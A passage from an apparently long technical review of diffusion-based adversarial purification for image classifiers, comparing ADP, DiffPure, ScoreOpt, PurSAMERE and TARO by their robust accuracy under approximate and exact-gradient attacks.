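| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks | 81.89% | 76.30% | 82.13% | 90.34% |
| DiffPure | 90.92% | 90.53% | 90.33% | 90.16% |

RayS uses only the class that the system returns, while Square Attack and SPSA also use its scores. ADP came last in every column. Its 68.55% under SPSA is well below the 80.80% that Yoon and colleagues measured, even though the larger classifier should have helped. Li and colleagues drew a tenth as many samples per step but measured the loss over a much shorter distance, which may have given better gradient estimates. The 68.55% is about as low as Yoon and colleagues' results with BPDA+EOT, which further suggests that BPDA was too weak.

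Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier may not help either. When Lee and Kim tried this with diffusion purifiers, one classifier's robust accuracy fell from 69.03% on its own to 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 noising steps and 52.97% behind one with 200. They didn't test ADP this way, but its added noise could also blur the features that such a classifier relies on.

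### How much of the protection is randomness?

ADP may protect a third of its images because it removes their perturbations, or because the attacker can't predict the noise. One way to separate these explanations is to tell the attacker which noise the defence will use. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this with two purifiers built like DiffPure. One adds fresh noise throughout denoising, while the other adds noise only at the start and then denoises deterministically, as ADP does.

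Under PGD with 20 steps and ten draws per step, the two purifiers had robust accuracies of 47.27% and 42.19%. When Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the starting noise, the deterministic purifier lost almost all of its robustness, while the random one kept much of it. The random purifier's robustness collapsed only when the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers resist attacks mainly by hiding the most effective direction of attack, and are poor at removing perturbations.

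None of the three re-evaluations of ADP reports a test with the random seed fixed. Croce and colleagues ran one on a different defence, whose robust accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 56.4%. Since ADP's only randomness is its starting noise, Liu and colleagues' result suggests that ADP would lose most of its remaining 34% robust accuracy. It may hold up better than their deterministic purifier, though, because it averages ten runs, and an attacker who knew all ten noise draws would still need a single perturbation that fools the average.

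The protection could still be real even if it collapsed against an attacker who knew the noise. In the earlier example with a data point at −1 and a flaw between −0.7 and −0.6, an attacker who knows that the defence will add 0.2 can move the point by 0.15 and land in the flaw. Without that knowledge, the same move usually misses. Randomized smoothing depends on the same effect. An attacker who knew the noise in a single copy could often fool the base classifier on that copy, yet the majority answer over fresh noise has a mathematical guarantee. ADP has no such guarantee at 8/255, but a defender can keep the noise secret by drawing it afresh for every image. An attacker could then realistically know the noise only by learning the seed or the state of the random number generator.

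Other groups have found a smaller role for randomness. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) reports that diffusion purifiers still provide a gain of 23.7% on CIFAR-10 after controlling for randomness, about half of the 46% measured with EOT. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that DiffPure kept 67% robustness with a single fixed seed and 88% with random seeds, and that an energy-based purifier was equally robust either way. Stronger attacks leave DiffPure with little more than half of that 88%, so the attack in that experiment was probably too weak to show how much protection came from the noise.

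Randomness also gives an attacker more chances. If an attacked image fools the defence on 10% of runs, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing each image once underestimates this risk. It adds that averaging gradients over all noise draws, as EOT does, can make an attack ineffective, and it targets selected vulnerable purification runs instead. *DiffBreak* attributes the apparent robustness of diffusion purifiers to inaccurate gradients and to tests of a single random purification, and reports that this robustness collapses once the attacker can resubmit.

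ADP's averaging should make its answers steadier than those of a single purification run. Croce and colleagues ran ADP five times on the same attacked images, and its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.54 points. If every answer had been random, with a one-in-three chance of being right, the standard deviation would have been about 1.5 points. The smaller figure would fit, for example, if about one image in eight had an even chance of being classified correctly and the rest always gave the same result. In that case, an attacker who could resubmit images without limit would lower ADP's robust accuracy by about six more points, to around 28%. Five runs are too few for a firm estimate, and images that fail only rarely would add to the loss.

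## How does it differ from purification by a full reverse diffusion process?

DiffPure, a diffusion purifier that appeared a year after ADP, also adds Gaussian noise to an image and then removes it with a network trained by DSM. The main difference is that DiffPure removes the noise by solving the reverse SDE, the equation that a diffusion model uses to generate new images.

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, time t runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. DiffPure first takes the input x to an intermediate time t*,

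x(t*) = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z, with a = exp(−∫₀^t* β(u) du),

where z is standard Gaussian noise and β sets how fast noise enters. It then solves

dx = −½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

backwards from t* to 0. Here s(x, t) is the network's estimate of the score at time t, and dw is fresh Gaussian noise. The network receives t as an input, so it always knows how noisy the image should be. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses t* = 0.1 and time steps of 0.001, which makes 100 steps. The classifier sees the result of a single run.

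The factor √a shrinks the image slightly as the noise grows. Dividing by √a undoes this and leaves x + σz, with σ = √((1 − a)/a). Apart from this change of scale, DiffPure's first stage is the same as ADP's.

### ADP's update is a step of the probability-flow ODE

Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, write the probability-flow ODE of a general diffusion process as

dx = [f(x, t) − ½g(t)²∇log p_t(x)] dt,

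where f is the process's steady drift and g is the strength of its noise. When the noise simply grows and the image doesn't shrink, f is zero. The variance σ² then increases by g² dt = 2σ dσ, and the equation becomes

dx = −σ∇log p_σ(x) dσ.

The raw output of ADP's network is s(x) ≈ σ∇log p_σ(x), so this is simply dx = −s(x) dσ. Lowering the noise level by a small amount α means setting dσ = −α, which gives

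x_new = x + α s(x).

Each ADP update solves the probability-flow ODE for one step by Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for such equations. The step size α is the amount by which σ falls.

To remove all the noise, the step sizes must add up to the 0.25 of noise that ADP added. Ten steps that each remove 5% of the remaining noise add up to only 0.10. ADP's clean accuracy suggests that its real steps were probably larger, but nothing in the method makes them add up to 0.25. A smaller total leaves noise in the image the classifier receives, and a larger one pushes the image past the denoised result.

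A single step of size σ gives x + σs(x), which is Tweedie's estimate of the clean image. Several smaller steps can end somewhere different. In the earlier example with data points at −1 and +1, one step from 0.6 with σ = 1 leads to 0.537, a weighted average of the two data points. Four steps of 0.25 from the same start pass through 0.584, 0.649 and 0.819 and end at 1.000. As σ falls, the two peaks of the density separate, and the later steps can move toward the nearer one.

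### What the fresh noise changes

The reverse SDE can be written in the same units. A step that lowers the noise level from σ to σ − α is approximately

x_new = x + 2α s(x) + √(2σα) z.

DiffPure thus moves twice as far along the network's output as the ODE does, and then puts some noise back. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.0125, the ODE step shortens the noise from 13.9 to 13.2. The SDE step first shortens it to 12.5 and then adds fresh noise with a length of 4.4, which brings the total back to 13.2. (Langevin dynamics adds as much noise after the shorter step, which is why it made no progress in the earlier example.)

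Over a full run, the fresh noise DiffPure adds has the same total variance as its starting noise. By the end, DiffPure has replaced much of the original randomness with new draws, whereas ADP's result depends only on the first draw.

ADP also differs from DiffPure in that its network has to infer the noise level from the image and its steps follow no fixed schedule. If an image contains more noise than expected, ADP could in principle take longer steps, while DiffPure would keep to its schedule.

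### Noise levels and network calls

Diffusion models like DiffPure's usually increase β linearly from 0.1 to 20. The integral of β up to t* = 0.1 is then 0.1095, which gives a = 0.896 and σ = 0.34. This σ applies to pixel values between −1 and 1, the range these networks use. On ADP's scale from 0 to 1, σ is half as large, 0.17.

| | ADP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at the start, σ | 0.25 | 0.17 |
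| Fresh noise during a run | None | 0.17 in total |
| Network knows the noise level | No | Yes |
| Steps per run | About ten | 100 |
| Network calls per run | 20 | 100 |
| Runs per image | Ten | One |
| Network calls per image | 200 | 100 |

DiffPure starts with about two thirds as much noise as ADP. A full 8/255 attack, measured along its own direction, is about ten standard deviations of DiffPure's noise and seven of ADP's. The DiffPure paper proves that the distributions of clean and attacked images get closer as noise increases. The theorem also covers ADP's noise, but it doesn't establish that either amount is enough to hide an attack.

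ADP makes twice as many network calls as DiffPure, but DiffPure's calls are slower. Based on its timings, each DiffPure call takes about 0.105 seconds, or 1.9 times as long as its classifier, while each ADP call takes about 0.8 times as long as ADP's classifier. If DiffPure averaged ten runs, as ADP does, it would need 1,000 calls per image.

### DiffPure's own comparison

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification", which introduced DiffPure, describes ADP as a variant of Langevin dynamics that doesn't use forward diffusion and backward denoising. To show that these two steps matter, the paper keeps DiffPure's network and changes the purification method. It tests each version in front of a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, using AutoAttack with perturbations limited to 8/255.

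| Purification | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin dynamics (LD-SDE) | 87.36% | 38.54% |
| Probability-flow ODE | 90.79% | 39.86% |
| Reverse SDE (DiffPure) | 89.02% | 70.64% |

The ODE version keeps the starting noise and the schedule but leaves out the fresh noise. It is the closest of the three to ADP.

LD-SDE changes much more. It starts from the unmodified input x_in and follows

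dx = ½λ[s(x, 0) − (x − x_in)/v] dt + η√λ dw

for one unit of time. The network always gives the score for t = 0, as if the image were clean, and a second term pulls the image back towards the input. The developers tried 96 combinations of v, λ and η. The best was v = 100, λ = 0.1 and η = 1, at which the pull is almost zero.

With these settings, the fresh noise adds up to a σ of about 0.16 on ADP's scale, close to DiffPure's starting noise, so the amount of noise alone doesn't explain LD-SDE's poor result. DiffPure's developers suggest that the score for clean images is unreliable once an image is noisy or attacked, which fits what Song and Ermon found when they trained at a single weak noise level. ADP avoids this problem because its network learned from many noise levels, so LD-SDE's result is a poor predictor of ADP's.

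Most of the gap of almost 31 points between the ODE and the reverse SDE probably came from an attack that worked better against the ODE, rather than from the SDE's fresh noise. The attack used the adjoint method, whose gradients proved inaccurate for DiffPure. With exact gradients, Liu and colleagues found a gap of only five points between similar purifiers. The 38.54% for Langevin dynamics came from the same kind of attack, so a better one might lower it too.

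### Better solvers and the right amount of randomness

Zhang, Luo and Zhang tried to improve DiffPure in three ways, starting with the forward process. DiffPure shrinks the image as it adds noise. They argue that adding noise without shrinking the image suits purification better, because two different images stay distinguishable for longer. They define two one-dimensional data points at h and −h as hard to distinguish once the noise reaches h/3.

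After the change of scale described earlier, that happens at the same σ in both processes, and only the time t at which they reach it differs. Any practical benefit must therefore come from the trained network or from how the steps are spaced. Purify++ uses EDM, a later diffusion model that generates better images than DiffPure's, so it also has a better network.

The second change was to the solver. Euler's method uses the direction at the start of a step, while Heun's method also evaluates the direction at the end and averages the two. Zhang and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with PGD attacks on the classifier alone.

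| Diffusion steps | FID, Euler | FID, Heun | Robust accuracy, Euler | Robust accuracy, Heun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22.4 | 3.7 | 88.04% | 88.07% |
| 50 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 88.79% | 88.94% |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 89.32% | 89.35% |

These step counts cover the whole range of noise levels, of which a purifier uses only about the last third. With few steps, Heun's method generates much better images but hardly affects purification. Zhang and colleagues think this is because a purifier starts from a lightly noised photograph, so numerical errors have less chance to build up. A better solver is therefore unlikely to improve ADP much, though the attack in this test was weak.

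Liu and colleagues found something similar with exact gradients, but only for deterministic purification. They used the same diffusion network with and without fresh noise, and varied the number of network calls. They attacked it using PGD with 20 steps and ten draws per step.

| Network calls | Clean, with fresh noise | Robust, with fresh noise | Clean, deterministic | Robust, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
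| 5 | 49.51% | 21.78% | 89.65% | 42.19% |
| 10 | 73.34% | 36.72% | 88.96% | 43.16% |
| 20 | 81.45% | 45.21% | 87.89% | 41.70% |
| 100 | 85.94% | 47.27% | 88.38% | 42.19% |

The deterministic version works as well with five calls to the score network as with 100, but the version that adds fresh noise needs far more than five, even for clean images. Leaving out the fresh noise is therefore the right choice if ADP is to take only about ten steps, and ten should be enough as long as they remove all the noise.

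The third change in Purify++ was a setting λ for the amount of randomness. It blends the ODE with Langevin dynamics:

dx = [f − ½(1 + λ²)g²∇log p_t(x)] dt + λg dw.

Setting λ = 0 gives the ODE, setting λ = 1 gives the reverse SDE, and all values from 0 to 1 produce the same distribution of images at each noise level. In ADP's notation, the step is x + (1 + λ²)αs(x) + λ√(2σα) z, so adding λ to ADP would not require retraining its network.

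On MNIST, with attacks of up to 0.25 per pixel value, robust accuracy was 90.51% at λ = 0 (the ODE), 93.36% at 0.75 and 92.98% at 1. The best setting beat the ODE by almost three points but was nearly the same as λ = 1. On CIFAR-10, controlling the randomness raised robust accuracy from 89.26% to 90.08%. The attacker ignored the purifier in all these tests, so the results don't show how much randomness is best against a stronger attack.

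Under BPDA+EOT, Purify++ had 83.33% robust accuracy and DiffPure had 81.40%. This lead is small, since the Purify++ result varied by 1.18 points between runs, and BPDA also did not distinguish good purifiers from bad ones in Lee and Kim's tests. Zhang and colleagues report no attack with exact gradients, so it is unclear whether Purify++ is more robust than DiffPure.

### How robust reverse diffusion is under corrected attacks

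The kind of attack missing from Purify++, which uses exact gradients through the purifier, is also hard to program correctly. *DiffBreak* found errors in all the earlier code it examined for computing these gradients. For example, a popular library for solving SDEs rounds time values internally, and code that didn't allow for this called the network at slightly different times in the forward and backward passes.

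*DiffBreak* measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 48.05%, using corrected gradients, only ten attack steps and one purification of each attacked image. Liu and colleagues had measured 48.93% with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step. Both figures are close to those from Lee and Kim and from Li and colleagues, so DiffPure's accuracy for a single run seems fairly well established.

A single run does not fully evaluate a random defence, however, so *DiffBreak* purified each image ten times and scored the results in two ways. The stricter score requires all ten answers to be correct, which matters if an attacker can submit the image ten times. The other takes a majority vote, which is closer to ADP's averaging. The tests used 256 CIFAR-10 images, a WideResNet-70-16 and the 8/255 limit, with AutoAttack for the exact gradients.

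| Gradient | DiffPure, all ten correct | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, all ten correct | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |

Exact gradients lower DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy by 33 points, almost the same loss as ADP's in Lee and Kim's tests. Corrected gradients also mattered more than a specialised attack strategy. The exact-gradient attack by Wang and colleagues had left DiffPure with 36.91% accuracy by the stricter count, more than twice the figure with corrected gradients. Their selective attack, rerun with corrected gradients, reduced majority-vote accuracy to 38.28%, which differs from the ordinary AutoAttack result by three images.

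*DiffBreak* explains these results by proving that an attacker who differentiates through the whole defence steers the score network so that it no longer leads back to the distribution of clean images. The theorem is useful because it makes clear that a good diffusion model is sure to return a clean image only if its score network is accurate on attacked inputs. But it doesn't predict how many attacks will succeed.

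An attacker still gains from targeting the classifier as well as the purifier. In DiffPure's experiments, an attack that only pushed the purifier's output as far as possible from its input left robust accuracy at 85.04%. Attacking both together reduced it to 75.91%, even with the inaccurate adjoint gradients.

DiffPure does much worse against smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels, which survive the added noise better than pixel-level grain does. *DiffBreak* created such changes with learned filters and limited them using a neural-network measure of visual difference instead of an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. With 128 purifications per image and a majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy was 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with another. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did no better, at 0.78%. These figures aren't comparable with those at the 8/255 limit, because the smooth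 changes may be larger. ADP would probably be vulnerable to the same attack, since its network also learned to remove fine-grained noise and keep broad patterns.

MimicDiffusion, a newer design, has the same trouble with exact gradients. It generates a picture from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%, but their attack received no useful gradient through the guidance. When *DiffBreak* supplied that gradient, accuracy fell to 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 runs.

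### Where does DiffPure's lead over ADP come from?

Lee and Kim measured 46.84% robust accuracy for DiffPure and 33.48% for ADP. Part of DiffPure's lead may come from how each system reaches its answer. In *DiffBreak*, DiffPure scored 39.45% with a majority vote over ten runs, only about two points above ADP's result with the same type of classifier. However, the attacks differed, and the margin of error with 256 images is about six points, so this doesn't show that the two methods are equally robust.

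ADP's greater starting noise doesn't explain the lead. Li and colleagues varied the number of noising steps in DiffPure, apparently with the same classifier they used to test ADP. The noise levels in this table are on ADP's scale and assume the usual schedule.

| Purifier | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 0.17 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| DiffPure, 120 steps | 0.20 | 91.01% | 44.53% |
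| DiffPure, 140 steps | 0.24 | 89.45% | 48.43% |
| DiffPure, 150 steps | 0.26 | 87.89% | 49.02% |
| ADP | 0.25 | 87.93% | 37.65% |

At about the same noise level, the two purifiers have nearly identical clean accuracy, but DiffPure is 11 points more robust. The extra noise therefore seems to help DiffPure more than ADP.

Part of the difference comes from the fresh noise added during denoising. Liu and colleagues tested a DiffPure-like purifier whose robust accuracy was 47.27% when the attacker knew none of the noise. It fell to 45.41% when the attacker knew only the starting noise, to 35.25% with only the fresh noise, and to 16.80% with both, so the fresh noise protects this purifier more than the starting noise does. Adding more randomness to DiffPure's denoising raised its robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered its clean accuracy by four points.

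The network matters at least as much. All results in the next table come from Liu and colleagues, who used exact gradients and the attack with 20 steps and ten draws.

| Diffusion network | Starting noise, ADP's scale | With fresh noise | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.17 | 47.27% | 42.19% |
| DDPM++, used in DiffPure | 0.17 | 55.96% | Not reported |
| EDM | 0.25 | 62.50% | 60.45% |

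DDPM and DDPM++ follow the same diffusion process, but DDPM++ is a larger network and almost nine points more robust. EDM is more robust still, though it also starts with more noise. Fresh noise raises its robustness by only two points. Lee and Kim likewise found that fresh noise stopped helping once they doubled the number of noising steps.

The deterministic EDM purifier is especially useful to compare with ADP because both begin with σ = 0.25 and add no noise afterwards. The attack on EDM was weaker than the ones that cut ADP's robust accuracy to about a third. When Liu and colleagues repeated their attack on three other purifiers with 200 steps and 20 draws, robust accuracy fell by six or seven points. A similar drop would leave EDM at about 53%, some 20 points above ADP. The gap probably comes from EDM's better network, which takes the noise level as an input, and from a schedule that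 removes all the noise. Fresh noise can't explain it, since neither purifier adds any.

Lee and Kim's deterministic version of DiffPure seems to suggest the opposite. It used DiffPure's network and schedule, yet its robust accuracy of 35.96% was barely higher than ADP's. But if it started from DiffPure's usual noise level, it had only two thirds as much noise as ADP, and more noise would probably have helped it.

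The network seems the more likely cause. ADP's clean accuracy matches DiffPure's at the same noise level, so its steps apparently remove enough noise for the classifier. But averaging ten runs may have raised that accuracy, and steps that work well on clean images could still work badly on attacked ones.

Replacing ADP's adaptive rule with ten equal steps of 0.025, which add up to 0.25, could separate the two explanations if the network, classifier, starting noise and ten runs stayed the same. This needs no retraining and halves the number of network calls. If robust accuracy under PGD+EOT with exact gradients rose well above 33%, the adaptive steps would explain the low robustness. If it hardly changed, the next test would use EDM's network in the same procedure, with the noise level as an input. Adding fresh noise to both versions, with enough steps to remove it, would then measure the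 effect of randomness.

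## Can the score serve as an objective to minimise instead of a direction to follow?

ADP moves an image along the score without checking whether the result has improved. Several later purifiers define a loss that is low for images a denoiser reconstructs well, and search near the input for an image with a low loss. Their papers report much higher robust accuracy than ADP's, but mostly under attacks that used approximate gradients.

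### Where following the score can end

Hoang and colleagues object that a purifier that follows the score may stop at a saddle, or at a point where errors in the network make the score zero, instead of at a peak. In the earlier example with data points at −1 and +1 and σ = 0.5, the score is zero near each data point and also at 0, halfway between them. The equivalent point between two photographs is a saddle, because the density rises towards either photograph and falls in the other directions.

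This objection applies more to long runs than to ADP. ADP takes about ten steps, and the raw output normally has a norm of around 55 on noisy images, so ADP is unlikely to come close to a zero of any kind.

Reaching a true density peak can also be a problem. Samples of high-dimensional Gaussian noise lie in a thin shell around the centre, so the centre looks like none of them even though it has the highest density. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched diffusion models for images of unusually high density and often found cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, even when the training data contained no such images. A purifier that increases density too much may remove detail the classifier needs.

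### ScoreOpt minimises the denoising error

Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, turned the training loss of a diffusion model into a purifier called ScoreOpt. (The same three researchers developed Purify++.) ScoreOpt starts from the attacked image x_a and changes it by gradient descent to reduce

E‖D(x + σz) − x‖².

Here z is Gaussian noise and D(y) = y + σ²s(y, σ) is the denoiser given by Tweedie's formula. Training adjusts the network's weights to make this error small on clean images, whereas ScoreOpt keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

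In the two-point example, the loss is about 0.64 at the midpoint and 0.07 at +1, although the score is close to zero at both. At the midpoint, the added noise pushes the denoiser's output towards one data point or the other, and neither is a good match for 0. A search that minimises the loss will therefore move away from the midpoint, but it has no information about which side the image came from. If an attacker moves −1 to +0.1, the search ends near +1, as does a purifier that follows the score.

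ScoreOpt draws each step's noise level at random from a range the defender chooses, instead of working down a schedule, so a few steps can cover both weak and strong noise. One version, ScoreOpt-O, updates the image itself. The other, ScoreOpt-N, adds noise, optimises the noisy image and then denoises it in a single step. In the main tests of ScoreOpt-N, the range was a single value, so the noise level was fixed.

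With nothing to hold the image near the input, both clean and robust accuracy fell considerably once ScoreOpt took enough steps. Zhang and colleagues first added a penalty λ‖x − x_a‖². This kept clean accuracy high but greatly reduced robust accuracy, probably for the same reason that guidance weakened GDMP. They then compared the two images after denoising:

‖D(x + σz₁) − D(x_a + σz₂)‖².

Adding noise to x_a and denoising it should remove part of the attack, so this term preserves the content while keeping less of the perturbation. With this term, both accuracies stabilised as the number of steps grew. When ScoreOpt takes only a few steps, the plain loss also works well and needs less memory.

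*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) proposes a similar search, called likelihood maximisation, which also minimises the diffusion loss over the image, within a set optimisation budget.

The table gives ScoreOpt-N's results on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and the 8/255 limit. The noise levels are in the units of ScoreOpt-N's diffusion model.

| Attack | Noise level | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
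|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier alone | 0.25 | 93.11% | 92.30% |
| BPDA+EOT | 0.50 | 93.44% | 90.59% |
| PGD+EOT, approximate gradients | 0.25 | 95.02% | 67.68% |

Zhang and colleagues changed the noise level and number of steps from one attack to another, so no single version of ScoreOpt has all these accuracies. A real defender would have to choose one setting before knowing the attack.

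Under SPSA, ScoreOpt had 91.8% robust accuracy, compared with 80.8% for ADP in the same set-up with 1,280 queries. Much of this gap may come from ScoreOpt's clean accuracy, which was about 5 to 9 points higher than ADP's in the BPDA+EOT and PGD+EOT tests with the same classifier. SPSA was also the weakest attack on ADP once ADP added noise, so high accuracy against it is poor evidence of robustness.

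ScoreOpt doesn't add much to a classifier that is already robust. An adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 had a robust accuracy of 72.57% with ScoreOpt, and Zhang and colleagues list the same kind of model at 72.46% without a purifier. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the accuracies are 89.06% with ScoreOpt and 86.72% without a purifier.

### Attacking a purifier that contains an optimisation

An attacker needs more derivatives against ScoreOpt than against ADP. One step of gradient descent on a loss ℓ is x − η∇ℓ(x), where η is the step size, and its derivative is

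I − η∇²ℓ(x).

The matrix ∇²ℓ contains second derivatives of the denoiser. ADP's steps use the network's output directly, so an attacker who treats the step sizes as constants needs only first derivatives. Second derivatives take more memory and are easy to lose by accident because, as *TARO* explains, the PyTorch library's standard gradient function discards them unless the programmer asks for them.

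The attack then treats ∇ℓ as a constant and the derivative of the step as I, which makes it a form of BPDA. This happened with *CLIPure* (2025), which purifies an image's representation inside CLIP, a model that links images and text. One version uses a diffusion model to measure how natural a representation is, and the other uses the representation's similarity to that of a generic photo caption. *TARO* reports that restoring the missing derivatives reduced their robust accuracies from 88.0% and 91.1% to 0%.

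Zhang and colleagues found full gradients too demanding to compute, so they used an approximation inspired by Lee and Kim's surrogate attack. Their attacker differentiates a single denoising step instead of the whole search. To check the approximation, they attacked a one-step version of ScoreOpt with both exact and approximate gradients. Both attacks had a success rate of about 51% at the 8/255 limit. But gradient errors can build up over several steps, so this test doesn't validate the approximation for the 20-step version with 67.68% robust accuracy. Li and colleagues also criticise the surrogate attack for not computing the full gradient.

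*TARO* later attacked ScoreOpt-O using AutoAttack with full gradients through the whole optimisation, and measured 74.22% robust accuracy on 128 images. This doesn't establish ScoreOpt's robustness, because PGD+EOT with one-step gradients reduced robust accuracy to 64.96% in the same paper. AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD+EOT against ADP and DiffPure, so PGD+EOT with full gradients might well reduce ScoreOpt's accuracy further.

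### PurSAMERE searches for peaks

Hoang and colleagues designed PurSAMERE to find peaks specifically. They minimise the expected reconstruction error

R(x; σ) = E‖z + σs(x + σz, σ)‖²,

which is the ScoreOpt loss divided by σ². For small σ, they show that

R ≈ d + σ²‖s‖² + 2σ² tr(∇s),

where d is the number of pixel values and s is the score at x. The expansion follows from replacing s(x + σz) with s(x) + σ∇s(x)z and multiplying out the square. The term ‖z‖² averages to d. The product 2σzᵀs(x) averages to zero because the noise is symmetric, and 2σ²zᵀ∇s(x)z averages to 2σ² tr(∇s).

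This is Hyvärinen's score-matching objective, ½‖s‖² + tr(∇s), at a single image, apart from the constant d and a factor of 2σ². Adding noise to the image and then denoising it estimates the trace without the 3,072 backward passes an exact calculation needs.

The term ‖s‖² is zero at peaks, saddles and minima, so it doesn't distinguish them. The trace can help because it sums the curvature of log p over all directions. The curvature is negative in every direction at a peak, but positive in some directions at a saddle. If two points both have zero score, R is lower at the one with the lower trace. In the two-point example, the curvature is +12 at the midpoint, where R is 2.5, and about −4 at +1, where R is 0.3. These values of R lie on either side of d = 1.

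A negative total doesn't guarantee a peak. A saddle with curvatures of −4 and +1 has a total of −3, while a broad peak with −1 in both directions has a total of −2, so minimising R would favour the saddle. Hoang and colleagues therefore claim only that the term favours regions where the log-density curves downwards.

They do prove a stronger result for an idealised network whose score is the gradient of some function and is linear within separate regions. If that function has a single, sharply curved peak well inside a region, the minimiser of R approaches the peak exponentially fast as σ goes to zero. This happens because ∇s is constant in such a region, so only ‖s‖² changes, and it is smallest at the peak. The remaining error comes from noise large enough to carry the image out of the region.

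### The search over 232 noise levels

PurSAMERE uses Song and Ermon's score network with all its 232 noise levels, from σ = 50 down to 0.01. At each level it takes one step:

1. Estimate the gradient of R with four noise draws.
2. Move a distance of 1.5 in the direction that increases R fastest.
3. Estimate the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the current image and apply the second gradient, using the optimiser Adam.
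5. If the result is further than a set radius from the input, pull it back to that radius.

The temporary move uphill is called sharpness-aware minimisation. A narrow dip in R may exist only because of errors in the network, and moving 1.5 away leads out of it. In a broad valley, R is still low at that distance, so the search is more likely to end in one.

The theory covers small noise, but nearly half of the 232 levels have a σ of 1 or more. At σ = 50, an ideal denoiser returns something close to the average training image whatever the input, so the first steps should pull the image towards a blur. Adam rescales gradients, so even a weak pull can move the image a long way, although the radius limits the damage.

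The schedule for Adam's step size is ambiguous. Hoang and colleagues write that the step size falls from 0.1 to 0.001 as the noise decreases, and they call this essential, but the formula in their pseudocode makes the step size grow over the same range.

In the reported tests of PurSAMERE, the random seeds are fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. Hoang and colleagues chose this because Liu and colleagues had found that random purifiers lose much of their robustness when the attacker knows the noise. The attacker in the PurSAMERE tests knows the seeds from the start, so it doesn't need expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random runs.

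Hoang and colleagues also trained the classifier on purified copies of the training images, with half the loss coming from the originals and half from the copies. This gives up one of the main advantages of purification, which is that the defender can keep an existing classifier unchanged. This training also makes it unclear how much of the result comes from the search.

They tested three radii at the 8/255 limit, with 20 attack steps in each case.

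| Radius | Clean accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with known seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

A full 8/255 attack has a length of 1.74, so even the smallest radius is large enough to undo it. A larger radius lowers clean accuracy but helps greatly against BPDA. Someone who tested only against the attack on the classifier alone would have chosen the smallest radius, which is the worst of the three under BPDA.

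### PurSAMERE has faced only approximate gradients

The 69.08% was measured against BPDA with the identity, the kind of attack that led to an overestimate of ADP's robustness. Hoang and colleagues report no full-gradient test. Knowing the seeds removes the attacker's uncertainty about the noise but doesn't correct the direction of the gradient.

With the number of BPDA steps raised to 200, robust accuracy on 1,000 images was 67.9%. More steps hardly helped the attack against ADP either. ADP's results under BPDA+EOT were similar, with 70.01% robust and 86.14% clean accuracy. Exact gradients later cut its robust accuracy to about a third.

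PurSAMERE's apparent lead over other purifiers comes from comparing results under different attacks. Hoang and colleagues compare its 67.9% with 37.65% for ADP and 42.2% for DiffPure, and label those two results as BPDA+EOT. But those two figures come from Li and colleagues, who used exact gradients. The 39.16% that Hoang and colleagues quote as the previous best under known seeds comes from Liu and colleagues, who also used exact gradients.

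Hoang and colleagues justify BPDA by noting that clipping and iterative optimisation make the purifier hard to differentiate, but Du and colleagues computed full gradients through the 1,500 steps of the energy-based purifier from *Stochastic Security*. Each step follows a gradient obtained by backpropagation, so the attack needs second derivatives, as it would against PurSAMERE. With a smoother activation function in the energy model, the purifier's robust accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA+EOT and 6.08% under PGD+EOT with full gradients. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 86.08% to 41.76% in the same tests.

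These results show that a purifier can lose from half to nearly all of its apparent robustness when the attacker has the right gradient, but we can't predict PurSAMERE's true robust accuracy from them.

### TARO combines several noise levels

TARO, published three months after PurSAMERE, compares reconstructions of the image at different noise levels. Strong noise hides more of the attack but also removes detail, while weak noise keeps both. The two-level version, TARO-2, denoises the image once with weak noise to get a fine estimate u_f and once with stronger noise to get a coarse estimate u_c. It then forms the target

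u_c + γ(u_f − u_c),

and takes an Adam step to reduce the squared distance between the image and this target. If the weak noise level is t, the strong one is √(2t), so 0.02 goes with 0.2. In most of the CIFAR-10 tests, t falls from 0.25 to 0 over 20 steps.

When γ is between 0 and 1, the target lies between the coarse and fine estimates. The main tests use γ = 1.4, which puts the target beyond the fine estimate and exaggerates the detail that strong noise removes. For example, if a pixel is 0.5 in the coarse estimate and 0.8 in the fine estimate, its target is 0.92. Under PGD+EOT at the 8/255 limit, robust accuracy was 73.56% at γ = 0.5, 87.04% at 1.5 and 55.79% at 3.

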